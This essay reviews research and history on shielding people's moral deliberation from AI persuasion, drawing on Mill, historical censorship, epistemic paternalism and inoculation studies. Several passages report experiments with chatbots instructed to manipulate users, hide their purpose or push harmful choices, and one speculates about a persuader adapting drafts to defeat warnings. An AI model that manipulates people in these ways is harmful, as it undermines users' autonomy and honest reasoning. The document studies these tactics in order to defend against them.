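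Christiano replied that filtering was only a minority of his proposal, which also included reputation and liability, and that he would not build the filter Dai described. His AI system would assess a message's effects instead of guessing whether its sender is malicious or compromised. If the message leads the reader to a false belief, the system explains the error. If it contains a threat, the system helps her carry out her preferred policy for threats. Dai answered that the false claim might be a philosophical one, which neither the reader nor her system could recognise as false unless they had solved metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophical reasoning is and which kinds of it reliably lead to the truth.

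Christiano then said that he had misunderstood the attack. He had been thinking of people going about their business, whereas Dai was describing people who try to answer hard moral questions together while some of them sabotage the effort. Christiano's plan was to put off most moral deliberation until the period of rapid technological change ended. Until then, he suggested, people could tell their AI systems not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good, and could base new moral thinking on carefully chosen material. This comes close to a protected environment in which the AI system does much of the administrator's work.

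Christiano also conceded that for the case Dai had in mind, his proposal would closely resemble the filter Dai had sketched. A capable defender can tell which of two messages pushes harder towards a high rate, but not whether the push is suspicious or results from good reasoning, because it never sees the drafts that the attacker threw away. Christiano thought this problem could arise only when the right answer depends on things that other people know and the defender does not, or when someone wants to defer to a process that includes other people. For shared moral reflection that is a large exception, because people reflect together partly to learn what others know.

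That left him with two worries. The first, which concerned him more, was that people might stop thinking about morality together during the dangerous period, or keep arguing online and tell their AI systems not to protect them from the consequences. The second was that their communities might not recover mutual trust afterwards. Dai has since written that problems of this kind seem to need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, one so convincing that everyone agrees on the right way to reflect.

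A group of a hundred people with a fixed question is in a better position than a whole society, because its filter does not have to last. If the filter relies on a wrong guess about honest opinion, it spoils only one year's answer, and the next group can start with a different filter. After the year ends, the administrator could also let participants read a sample of the blocked messages to see whether the filter had kept out arguments they would have been glad to hear.

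### Whether people think for themselves with a vetted adviser

Vetting avoids part of Christiano's difficulty. An administrator who runs an AI interlocutor can store every draft the AI discards, so an inspector can look for the kind of selection that an outside filter misses. But even an honest adviser may do the participants' thinking for them. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested whether people who take moral advice from an AI system weigh its reasons or just follow its recommendation.

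Their first study gave 189 people in the UK six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. For each dilemma, participants read four sentences of advice, written by GPT-4o, that argued for either the selfish or the generous choice. The researchers told some participants that ChatGPT had written the advice and others that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers roughly 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read generous advice. The label made no detectable difference to the advice's influence, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

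The second study tested whether an adviser's record matters. After answering a dilemma, 490 people put their own questions to "AdviceAI", which was really GPT-4o. For about half of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless advice, such as suggesting daily interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. People rated this version about 71 points lower out of 100 than the competent one. Everyone then received advice on the original dilemma that was presented as AdviceAI's but came from the first study. Answers changed by an average of 18.5 points, and the adviser's earlier performance had no detectable effect on the change.

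In the third study, 663 people received a recommendation to act selfishly with good reasons, with no reasons beyond a restatement of the dilemma, or with absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish choice, and good reasons had no detectable additional effect. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each piece of advice separately and defer to it if it seems good enough.

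The conclusion may be too strong. Most adults can think of the reasons for selling a laptop at the higher price without help, so the "good" reasons may have told participants nothing new. Reasons could matter more for a question about people who will live 200 years from now, which raises more considerations that participants might never have met. The stakes were also low and the advice was short, and Landes and colleagues suspect the effects may not last. The pattern is still a problem for vetting, because if participants give no weight to an adviser's record, they will not notice that an approved interlocutor has become unreliable as long as what it says sounds sensible. Most participants in the third study also reported that the recommendation had not affected their answers, so asking them would not reveal the problem either.

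### An interlocutor that disagrees

One response is to build an interlocutor that makes no recommendation. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called CONSIDER, which argues against its user on subjects such as abortion, immigration or war. Its aim comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* that an opposing view is worth hearing because it may be right or partly right, and because answering it, even when it is wrong, makes people understand their own position instead of holding it out of habit. Since none of these benefits requires anyone to change their mind, Hohnen-Ford and colleagues do not count movement towards the middle as success. A person who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration may have reconsidered, or may just be tired or deferring to the machine.

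The user first chooses a topic and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular action in a war was justified. An AI agent asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary that she can correct. A separate agent uses the summary to design an opponent with its own core values, claims and commitments that it will not give up. A third agent then plays the opponent in an argument with the user, asking questions and trying to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about values. At the end, other models analyse the transcript and show the user where the sides agreed, where they differed, and how much she acknowledged uncertainty.

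Hohnen-Ford and colleagues fix the opponent's profile in advance because a chatbot that invents its position as it goes tends to drift towards the user's wording and assumptions. The user would then be arguing with an inverted version of their own view. An administrator of a protected environment can also inspect a written profile before any participant meets the opponent, which is much harder to do with a free conversation.

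Nobody has yet tested whether CONSIDER helps people understand their own values. Sixteen experts tried it in February 2026 and identified several risks. People may come to prefer arguing with a machine, because it has no social consequences, and may argue less with one another. A strong challenge may harden a view that is part of someone's identity, or turn the conversation into a contest to win. The opening summary is a particular weak point, because a user who keeps approving the system's account of her beliefs may gradually replace her own vocabulary with the system's. Her right to correct the summary is only a partial safeguard, since the deference that Landes and colleagues found suggests that many users would accept a summary that seemed good enough.

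The experts' concern about narrow values matters most for a group. Language models have documented moral and political biases, and CONSIDER draws all its opponents from one family of models, Meta's Llama 3. If all hundred participants practised against it, they might hear only one version of the other side and believe they had heard all of it. Using several models or inviting people who really hold the opposing views would widen the range, but the administrator would have to vet every one of them.

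## The case for open argument, and the record of protective censorship

Vetting every opponent means someone decides which opposing views the hundred participants hear. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill denied that anyone had the right to decide this for other people, however good their motives. The book's second chapter remains the classic argument for letting every opinion be heard.

### Why a good censor is not enough

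Mill starts from the possibility that the censor is wrong. Most people admit that they make mistakes, he observes, but few take precautions against being mistaken about any particular opinion. He then considers the objection that governments already collect taxes and go to war on fallible judgement, so they should also be able to ban opinions they feel sure are harmful. He replies that acting on an opinion that has survived open challenge is different from acting on one that people are forbidden to challenge. A government can discover that a tax was a mistake because people are free to complain about it, and banning the complaints would remove its means of finding out.

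Some censors argue that a belief is too useful to society to question, without claiming that it is true. Mill answers that usefulness is also a matter of opinion, so these censors still treat their own judgement as infallible. Similarly, an administrator could say that she has no view about the right discount rate and blocks only messages that would harm the discussion. She could still be wrong about what harms it, and the people she blocks cannot argue the point in front of the participants.

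Better administrators would not solve the problem. Mill's example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, who Mill thought had better grounds than any other ruler for trusting his own judgement. Marcus allowed the persecution of Christians because he believed that worship of the old gods held society together. Historians now doubt how much of the persecution he ordered himself, but Mill's argument depends only on an intelligent and kind ruler having been wrong.

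Mill knew that false ideas often win, so showing that they do does not answer him. He called the belief that truth always survives persecution a pleasant falsehood, and he counted at least twenty outbreaks of the Reformation that the authorities crushed before Luther. He thought truth's real advantage is that people keep rediscovering it until it appears at a time when it can survive. He trusted people to correct their errors through discussion and experience, as long as they still have the means to do so. An AI system that persuades someone of a falsehood in one conversation therefore does not refute him, but one that left her unwilling to listen to anybody else would be a much bigger problem for his argument.

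Mill thought that, most commonly, each side of a dispute has part of the truth. Educated people in the eighteenth century largely admired their own civilization, and Rousseau attacked it. Mill considered Rousseau further from the truth overall than his opponents, but thought he understood the value of a simple life and the damage done by artificial manners, which they had overlooked. A filter that blocked writers for low overall accuracy would have blocked him. Similarly, someone who tells the hundred participants to adopt a rate of 3 per cent may be wrong about the rate but right that a rate near zero could demand a great deal from people who are poor today.

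Mill argues that even participants who already hold the right view would need to hear it attacked, because people who never have to defend a belief forget the reasons for it and eventually what it means. His example is the Christian who reveres the saying that the poor are blessed but takes his conduct from the customs of his class. Mill thinks people need to hear opposing arguments from someone who believes them and is doing his best to win, and that hearing them from their own teachers, with refutations attached, doesn't help much.

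The Catholic Church of Mill's day handled the problem by letting trusted priests read heretical books in order to answer them, while lay people needed special permission that was hard to get. Mill gave the Church credit for seeing that its teachers had to know the opposing case. But the priests had no more choice than anyone else about what to conclude, so he thought the practice made them clever advocates without making them free thinkers. A vetting office would divide people in much the same way. Its staff would read everything the mining company sent, while the participants, who had to reach a conclusion, would read only what the staff approved.

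Mill accepted some artificial settings for argument. When nobody was left to dispute a view, he wanted teachers to supply the missing opposition, as Socrates did by cross-examining people and medieval universities did by staging formal debates. The CONSIDER prototype follows the same idea. Mill would have objected to using it to replace real opponents who were asking to be heard.

He also considered a rule against unfair argument, which is the closest he came to the problem of manipulation. He thought sophistry and the suppression of facts were serious offences, but that people commit them in good faith so often that guilt can rarely be proved. He also expected any ban on abusive language to fall mainly on unpopular opinions. AI weakens the good-faith argument. A company that tests a thousand drafts on parents of sick children is not making an honest mistake, and its records would prove it.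 But the participant who receives the winning draft cannot see those records, so guilt remains hard to prove.

Mill's account of who benefits from debate fits AI persuasion even less well. He conceded that free discussion often makes committed partisans more extreme, and he expected the benefit to go to calmer bystanders who listen to both sides. A private message written for a single reader has no bystanders, and nobody who could answer it knows it exists. A rule restricting outside argument to a public board would therefore let bystanders hear more of the debate than unrestricted private contact would. Rate limits and delays can also be compatible with his argument, since an administrator can apply them without permanently excluding any opinion.

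### Preserving a process nobody understands

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai gives a different reason for leaving people's arguments alone. He lists eight human flaws that he expects to be hard to fix even with AI help or enhanced intelligence. People have no moral theory without serious problems. They are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and they don't realize how bad. In practice, morality is a contest for status that punishes careful thinking in most places, and people can get much of what they want, such as power, only at someone else's expense. He adds that nobody understands the nature of philosophy well enough to know how to fix these flaws. More time to think would not by itself remove any of them.

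Dai is still hopeful, because people have made progress on these problems over a very long period. He can't explain how they did it, so he wants to preserve the conditions in which it happened and to give nobody the power to derail it permanently.

Ord, replying under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, says this is almost exactly how he sees the long reflection. In his view, philosophy, politics, civil society and religion have together, very messily, produced dramatic moral improvement over thousands of years, and he wants that to continue. He thinks people could do better than complete laissez-faire, but he is cautious about any formal structure because he fears getting stuck. He notes that the progress of the last three thousand years happened without such a structure.

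Another reader's comment supports Ord's caution. What people learn changes how they understand what they learn next, so someone who begins with world history may end up with different values from someone who begins with Eastern philosophy. Any formal programme has to choose an order, at least for the first week. In an open society, people start with different ideas and can compare the values they end up with.

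A third reader doubts that the progress is mysterious or that argument produced it. He thinks machines made slavery less useful to the rich, and cameras gave people a reason to look kind in public. He also thinks people's deeper attitudes have hardly changed, and cites their treatment of animals. If he is right, protecting open argument would protect the wrong thing. His explanation probably accounts for some of the change, but it does not fit American slavery well. Most economic historians think it was still profitable in 1860, after abolitionists had been attacking it for generations.

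Ord's preference for informality also depends on his plan to delay superintelligence. He imagines people reflecting with narrower tools, such as Wikipedia and programs that prove theorems. Those conditions are much more like the last three thousand years than a world in which AI systems already out-argue skilled human persuaders. Leaving people alone in such a world would not preserve the conditions that Dai and Ord value. Their caution applies most strongly to a single official structure for all of humanity. It applies less to a small group, because if a hundred people reflect badly for a year, everyone else can go on arguing.

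### Four attempts to protect people from ideas

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes that the future rulers of an ideal city should not begin dialectic, the testing of beliefs by question and answer, until they are thirty. He fears that a young man who cannot answer clever questions about what is honourable will lose the principles of justice he learned as a child before he finds better ones, and will then live by whatever flatters his desires. He compares young people who have just discovered argument to puppies that enjoy tearing at everyone near them, and says their behaviour gives philosophy a bad name.

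No city adopted Plato's rule delaying training in argument until thirty, so nobody found out whether it was a mistake. Aristotle joined Plato's own school at about seventeen, though it is unclear what he was allowed to argue about there. Mill recommended the kind of questioning the rule delayed for anyone who had simply picked up received opinions. The fear behind the rule is reasonable, and the delay would end for everyone selected for the training. But after thirty years of hearing only approved beliefs, especially in a city that also censors its poets, some people might no longer be able to question them.

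The Catholic Church first issued its Index of Forbidden Books in 1559 to protect believers from heresy. In March 1616 the cardinals responsible for the Index suspended Copernicus's *On the Revolutions* until it was corrected. They banned outright a work by the friar Paolo Foscarini, who had argued that a moving Earth was compatible with Scripture. According to their decree, the purpose was to keep the opinion from spreading further and damaging Catholic truth. In 1620 they published the corrections, which presented the Earth's motion as a device for calculation rather than a fact.

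The Church's position was more reasonable in 1616 than it looks now. Cardinal Bellarmine had written the year before that a real proof of the Earth's motion would oblige the Church to reconsider its reading of Scripture, but that he had not seen one. Astronomers could not yet detect the small shift in the stars' positions that a moving Earth should produce. But the ban discouraged Catholics from looking for such a proof and from publishing it if they found it. Astronomers beyond the Church's control kept working, and in the late 1720s James Bradley discovered a yearly change in the apparent positions of stars that the Earth's motion explained. In 1758 the Church dropped its general ban on books teaching that the Earth moves, but it kept Copernicus's book on the Index of banned books. In 1820 a Roman censor still refused to let a professor, Giuseppe Settele, print a textbook that treated the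 Earth's motion as a fact. The Church overruled the censor, and the 1835 edition of the Index was the first to leave Copernicus out, 219 years after his book was suspended.

In the summer of 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society posted large numbers of pamphlets to ministers, officials and other prominent white people in the South. A mob in Charleston broke into the post office, took the pamphlets and burned them. The local postmaster asked Washington what to do with any more that arrived. Amos Kendall, the Postmaster General, admitted that he had no legal power to keep them out, but he would not order their delivery. President Jackson asked Congress to ban such mail, arguing that it would incite slaves to revolt. Congress refused and in 1836 forbade postmasters to hold back mail unlawfully, but many Southern postmasters went on doing so until the Civil War.

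The House of Representatives also shut out the same arguments. From May 1836 it set aside all petitions about slavery without discussing them, which supporters defended as a way to keep the peace between North and South. Former president John Quincy Adams, then a member of the House, fought the rule until the House dropped it in December 1844. By that time the rule had backfired. Abolitionists had sent far more petitions than before, and Northerners who cared little about slavery had objected to losing their own right to be heard.

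Supporters of the bans claimed to be protecting white Southerners from an uprising like Nat Turner's in 1831, and sometimes to be protecting enslaved people from the violence that would follow one. Enslaved people had no say in this. White critics within the South soon had little say either, although Virginia's legislature had openly debated gradual emancipation as recently as 1832. The South became like the sealed room of Aristotle's friends, on the scale of a region. Northerners could still argue that slavery was wrong, but discussion did not lead the South to give up slavery, which ended there through a war.

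The Comstock Act of 1873 was meant to protect public morals, especially those of the young. It banned obscene material from the United States mail, along with information on how to prevent conception or obtain an abortion, and made no exemption for doctors. In 1876 a court convicted a New York physician, Edward Bliss Foote, of mailing advice on contraception. In 1929 a jury convicted Mary Ware Dennett of mailing a pamphlet on sex that she had first written for her own sons, and an appeals court overturned the verdict the next year.

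The law's mistakes were hard to notice because it kept Americans from sharing evidence that contraception was safe and useful. Some of the evidence came from the Netherlands, where the campaigner Margaret Sanger visited birth-control clinics in 1915, and some came from Americans who broke the law. In 1936 a federal court decided that doctors could receive contraceptives by mail, which for a time gave them a privilege rather like that of Mill's priests. Congress removed contraception from the act in 1971, after 98 years. Some people still think contraception is wrong, and most people would keep some limit on sending obscene material to children, but few now think adults needed protection from knowing how to avoid pregnancy.

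These cases are famous because the censors lost, so they cannot show how often protective censorship goes wrong. Historians have little to write about when a ban kept people away from a worthless idea or destroyed a good one. But in all three cases where censors enforced a ban, people beyond their reach did much to expose the mistake. A long reflection that placed all of humanity under one set of filters would have no one outside them to do this.

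### Goldman and the rules of evidence

The best counterargument comes from the American philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose 1991 article *Epistemic Paternalism* defends keeping some information from people to help them reach the truth. He questions the principle that whoever controls the evidence should give the decision-maker everything relevant when doing so takes almost no effort or expense. Courts routinely break this principle. The US Federal Rules of Evidence let a judge exclude relevant evidence when the danger that it will mislead or prejudice the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof, and they restrict evidence about a defendant's character and past crimes.

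Suppose a man on trial for robbing a shop has robbed two others. Those robberies make his guilt somewhat more likely, but jurors might give them far too much weight, or decide that he belongs in prison whatever he did this time. In that case, they will reach the truth more often without knowing about the earlier robberies. Goldman also points to experiments in which scientists don't know which patients received the real drug. He would judge each practice by whether it leads to more true beliefs and fewer false ones, so a general rule against withholding information would be a mistake.

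Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, notes that withholding evidence from jurors differs from ordinary paternalism, such as a law requiring seat belts, because it mainly benefits the defendant rather than the jurors. He still counts it as paternalism, partly because nobody asks the jurors to consent. Volunteers in a protected environment could consent to its rules in advance, so a common definition of epistemic paternalism as interference without consent would not cover them. But they could not consent to each omission without learning what the administrator had left out.

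American law gives political speech the strongest First Amendment protection but tightly restricts what people may say to influence a court, through rules of evidence, gag orders and professional ethics. Peters (2004) observes in *Adjudicative Speech and the First Amendment* that a court's decision can matter as much to society as a political one, so the difference needs a justification. The hundred participants don't fit neatly into either category, because they work like a jury but their subject is political.

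Courts have also made mistakes in excluding evidence. In 1827 Jeremy Bentham argued for admitting nearly all relevant evidence, in a book that the young Mill edited. Mill later attacked the English rule that witnesses had to profess belief in a God. The rule was supposed to protect courts from liars, but it excluded honest atheists and admitted those willing to lie about their faith. Parliament abolished it in 1869. A Mississippi court made a similar mistake when it tried Leon Chambers for killing a policeman in 1969. Another man had confessed to three friends, but the judge used the state's hearsay rule to keep them from testifying about the confessions. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1973.

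Withholding evidence may also fail to produce the intended ignorance. *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (2001) describes exclusion rules as blindfolds on jurors. Jurors can still guess at what they aren't told, and one who hears nothing about a defendant's past may assume that the lawyers are hiding something, with no one to correct her.

### What separates the better cases from the worse

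| Restriction | What it kept out | Was an end fixed in advance? | Who could find a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plato's proposed rule | A method of questioning beliefs | Yes, at age thirty | Rulers who had completed the training |
| The Index and Copernicus | The conclusion that the Earth moves | No | Astronomers beyond the Church's reach |
| Ban on abolitionist mail | The conclusion that slavery is wrong | No | Northerners |
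| Comstock Act, on contraception | A whole subject | No | Doctors abroad and Americans who broke the law |
| Rules of evidence | Certain kinds of evidence | Yes, at the verdict | Lawyers, appeal judges and the press |

The most important difference is between excluding a conclusion and excluding a kind of evidence. Lawyers may argue for guilt or innocence whatever evidence the judge excludes, whereas Southern postmasters aimed to exclude one side. An administrator who bans phone calls in synthetic voices restricts everyone equally, but if she bans arguments for rates above 2 per cent, she has answered part of the participants' question for them.

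Scale and time matter as well. A judge keeps information from a few jurors for the length of a trial, while everyone else may hear it. Lawyers for both sides know what she excluded and can contest or appeal her ruling. She has little to gain from either verdict, whereas the slaveholders who wanted abolitionist mail kept out had a great deal to lose if their neighbours read it. A badly chosen administrator of a protected environment could have a similar stake.

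People can sometimes learn which kinds of evidence lead juries astray, because the defendant either robbed the shop or did not. Even a well-designed protected environment has no known right answer against which to check a discount rate. An administrator who calls an argument misleading therefore needs some idea of where good reasoning would lead, which is what the participants are there to work out. Goldman's test of true and false beliefs is little help to her. Pritchard argues that true belief may not be the only thing worth promoting, since knowledge can be valuable in ways that a belief that merely happens to be true is not. Participants who arrived at a good rate because someone had hidden the case against it would be in the position Mill warned about.

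The distinction can be hard to apply to the photograph of a flooded village. Judges often decide whether jurors may see pictures of a victim's body by weighing what the pictures prove against the anger they are likely to cause. But a strong reaction to other people's suffering may be part of what the hundred participants need to reflect on. If the administrator excludes the photograph because it is upsetting, she has decided how much that reaction should count. She could instead require that every photograph have a known source, reach all the participants at once and stay open to reply.

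She could also publish everything she blocks, so that anyone except the participants can read it. Outsiders could then look for her mistakes while the year was still running, as lawyers do during a trial. When an appeal court finds that a judge wrongly kept out important evidence, it can order a new trial. The government would have to be equally willing to throw out the answer and convene another hundred people.

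## The case for training people to resist persuasion

The hundred participants go home when their year ends, whatever rules an administrator makes. The mining company can write to them there, and to everyone else who will vote on whether the government keeps its promise. Some researchers would therefore teach people to notice attempts to persuade them and to argue back, then let them read whatever they like. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, discusses the distorted conversations that Sharma and colleagues counted, and argues for teaching people skills that protect them however companies design their AI systems.

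Training people to resist persuasion does not require anyone to decide what others may hear, so most of Mill's case against censorship does not apply. The training is also cheap. Komissarov describes a field experiment in which researchers ran 90-second videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube ads, for about five cents a view, and viewers became better at recognising the techniques. At that price, a government could reach fifty million adults for $2.5 million.

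### A weakened dose

Those videos are a form of inoculation, which builds resistance to persuasion by warning people or showing them weakened examples in advance. The American psychologist William McGuire developed the theory in the early 1960s. He worked with beliefs that nearly everyone held and hardly anyone had heard questioned, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He thought these beliefs were fragile for the same reason that someone raised in a germ-free room is vulnerable to disease. His remedy was to give people counterarguments strong enough to make them defend the belief but too weak to change their minds.

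*Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* illustrates the two parts of an inoculation, a warning and a refutation, with a study on climate change. Researchers warned participants that some political actors try to mislead people on the subject, then gave them facts and arguments against the misleading claims before they met those claims at full strength. The warning motivates people to prepare, and the refutation gives them arguments to use. Some versions add practice by having people write the refutations themselves or play a producer of misinformation in the online game Bad News, where they use the tricks on others.

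In 1961 McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis found that people resisted an attack on their beliefs better after reading refuted counterarguments than after reading only arguments for those beliefs. Other researchers later repeated the experiment with 679 people and got mostly the same result. In 2010 John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 tests of inoculation theory and found that inoculation worked better than both supportive messages and no message at all. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites their pooled effects as 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations, so the average inoculated person resisted persuasion better than roughly 65 per cent of the comparison group.

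Inoculation worked about as well against arguments the treatment had not mentioned as against those it had. That would matter to the hundred participants, since no trainer can foresee what the company's system will write. But Banas and Rains found no significant evidence that a greater sense of threat increased resistance, although threat is central to McGuire's explanation. Protection also seemed to weaken after about two weeks.

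McGuire's method protects a belief whether or not it is true. Another widely shared belief he used was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to catch tuberculosis. Doctors stopped recommending this long ago, so anyone his training helped to defend it was defending a mistake. Mill's complaint about hearing the other side only from one's own teachers applies here. If the foundation ran the training in the first week, it could present the case for a higher discount rate in a weak form and refute it. Anyone who could make that case properly would then find the participants harder to persuade.

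Many later researchers have avoided this by inoculating people against techniques, such as scapegoating or false choices between two options, instead of against conclusions. Judges similarly exclude kinds of evidence without excluding any verdict. But techniques are also a rough guide to which messages people should resist. The message about the grandchild who will be alive in 2120 uses emotional language, yet the mother may still be glad to have read it.

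### Sharper judgement or more suspicion

Suppose a participant judges forty claims, half of them true. Before training she believes 16 of the true claims and 8 of the false ones. Afterwards she believes 12 of the true claims and 4 of the false ones. She makes four fewer mistakes about false claims but four more about true ones, so her total is unchanged. A researcher who showed her only false claims would report that training had halved her errors. Under signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to say yes or no, her ability is exactly the same before and after training.

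Critics think the game Bad News made people more inclined to call things false without making them better at telling true from false. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham report this pattern from a reanalysis of five experiments on such interventions, including one whose original report had left out the three true tweets that participants rated. A new experiment with the game in the same paper gave similar results.

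Other evidence is more favorable to training. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, which pools 42 studies, reports that inoculation lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of real information by 0.20. If training only made people more suspicious, real information should have lost credibility too. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports a much smaller gain. Inoculating people to think about accuracy made them slightly better at judging false claims for delaying climate action, but no better at judging the other kinds of statement tested.

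Reminding people to think about accuracy may account for much of the benefit of inoculation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a combined analysis of 33 experiments, with 37,075 people, in which inoculation improved discernment without causing general distrust. It also cites five studies, with 7,286 people, in which inoculation against emotional manipulation helped participants recognise the manipulation, but helped them judge truth only when researchers also prompted them to consider accuracy.

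*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) is the latest paper in the dispute, and its title is its conclusion. About 850 Americans took part in July 2026. Some read a briefing on the strategies behind misinformation, some got only an accuracy prompt or another short instruction, and some got nothing. Dropout was 15 per cent in the groups that read about strategies and 8 per cent in the others. The researchers calculate that this difference could not have reversed their main results, though it may have changed the size of the effects.

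Training probably sharpens judgement a little, at least when it includes a prompt to think about accuracy. Researchers can measure this with headlines because they know which ones are true, but nobody has a list of correct answers to moral questions. If persuasion changes participants' moral views less after training, they may have become more discerning or just more stubborn, and measuring how much their views changed cannot show which.

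### Warnings before a conversation with a chatbot

Most of these tests used headlines and posts, and *AI Watchdog* points out that training may not carry over to conversations in which helpful and manipulative replies alternate. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning of a few sentences before such a conversation. It told people that AI systems can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they may emphasise one side of an issue, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

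In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In a second, 1,216 discussed one of fifteen political topics with xAI's Grok 4.5. The systems argued against each person's starting view, or in a random direction if the person started near the middle. Without a warning, opinions moved about 8.4 points on a 0 to 100 scale towards the side the system took. Across both experiments, warnings reduced this movement by 48 per cent (margin of error 37 to 60 per cent) and did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI. Also telling some people in the second experiment which side the system would argue made no detectable difference.

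The work has not yet been peer reviewed, and the pooled reduction in movement was only about 2 raw points. But 48 per cent may understate the protection, because some of the movement is probably the usual drift of extreme ratings towards the middle, which a warning cannot prevent. If this drift made up 2 of the 8.4 points, a warning that removed 4 would have blocked nearly two-thirds of the real persuasion.

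Komissarov argues that being told about AI's failures is no substitute for being fooled by one. In his courses, students first trust AI systems too readily, then get caught out by invented facts or flattery, and finally learn when to accept an answer, check it or ask an expert. He admits that nobody has tested this approach rigorously with AI. Orchinik and Rand's study challenges his view, because their participants received only the forewarning part of an inoculation, without practice or counterarguments, and it still worked. But the participants had read the warning minutes earlier, so Komissarov could still be right that lasting habits require experience.

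Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared two kinds of notice. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, chosen because earlier participants had proved persuadable on them. Support rose by 12.6 points with no notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. Almost everyone in the unlabelled group already knew they were talking to an AI system, so the label added little information. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its purpose, support rose by only 6.3 points. These participants argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier.

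Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. This is roughly the notice that made no difference. The more useful notice depends on the honesty of whoever runs the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit, because a false one would mislead people. The mining company is unlikely to publish its chatbot's instructions unless the administrator requires it as a condition of access. Orchinik and Rand's general warning, by contrast, needs no cooperation from the persuader.

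In the British experiment, the chatbot could not adapt to the warnings because the researchers did not tell it which notice each person had seen. A real persuader would know that its audience had received a warning. It could test drafts on people who had read the same warning and keep the ones that still worked, or win trust by agreeing that people should be very careful with AI.

### Tags for manipulative replies

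DISARM, the interface whose users moved 3.3 points instead of 15.3, warns users and also marks the suspect sentences. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice tells the user that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag appears under any reply that applies emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on the reply highlights the phrase, names the tactic and explains which hidden aim it may serve. A summary shows what share of the replies used a tactic.

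The interface succeeded where tactic detectors do badly because it did not have to infer tactics from the conversation. Its designers made the manipulative chatbot choose its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and they took the tags from that plan. They also tried a classifier that saw only the conversation. Two of the designers labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed with each other only moderately, and the classifier's agreement with them was barely better than chance. An administrator could require such plans from a vetted AI interlocutor, though a plan may leave things out, but could not get them from a stranger.

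The 488 people in the main experiment discussed topics such as managing money with a chatbot that pushed them towards a harmful choice. Even with the tags, users went along without resistance in about 40 per cent of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than one in twenty. People with and without the tags ended up about 11 points more confident in their beliefs. The designers worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface that makes people feel safe enough to keep talking to a manipulator. Their experiment required at least seven messages, so it could not show how many people would otherwise have left.

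### Playing the part of a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested something closer to a lesson. In their game, LLMimic, people spend about fifteen minutes playing the role of a language model in training. They predict the next word in a text, imitate model answers, and choose between two acceptable answers according to a score that stands in for human preferences. They also produce persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a system uses emotion and personal details. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI instead. Everyone then took part in a scenario with imaginary money, talking with a chatbot that asked for a donation to a children's charity, tried to get money for no particular cause, or recommended hotels with some marked as featured.

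Among the 274 participants, the odds of giving in were 42 per cent lower after the game, which means that if half of the untrained people gave in, about 37 per cent of the trained ones would. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and nobody followed up with the participants later. The game raised people's scores on a questionnaire about understanding AI, but those scores did not predict who resisted, so it isn't clear why the game worked.

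Trained people gave in less often to both the scam and the charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may build a general resistance to persuasion, whether manipulative or legitimate. They see a hopeful sign in the amounts given by people who agreed to pay. The trained group gave the charity more than the untrained group did ($72 against $63) and the scammer less ($43 against $61). These averages come from small groups spending pretend money, so they are weak evidence of discernment.

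### A chatbot that encourages doubt

People who reflect on moral questions also need to change their minds for good reasons, and talking with AI may help them do so. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people discussed intellectual humility with GPT-4.1 for twelve minutes. The model kept its replies short and ended each one with an open question. In three four-minute stages, it asked participants to explain the idea, apply it to a situation, and invent examples where humility helps or its absence does harm. Another 200 people talked with the same model about health care, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

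Both groups rated themselves on a 7-point scale with statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong." The humility group gained 0.19 points more than the other group, and the difference was the same two weeks later among the 346 people who returned. In the humility group, 14.5 per cent improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 4.5 per cent of the other group.

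These results are all self-reported. After a friendly chatbot spent twelve minutes promoting humility, people described themselves as a little humbler. Mahjabin and Baten cite evidence that people's wish to look good doesn't distort such questionnaires much, but they did not measure whether anyone revised a belief. The study still gives some reason not to ban AI systems from a protected environment altogether. A vetted system that asks questions and takes no side on the discount rate could help participants find the weak points in their views.

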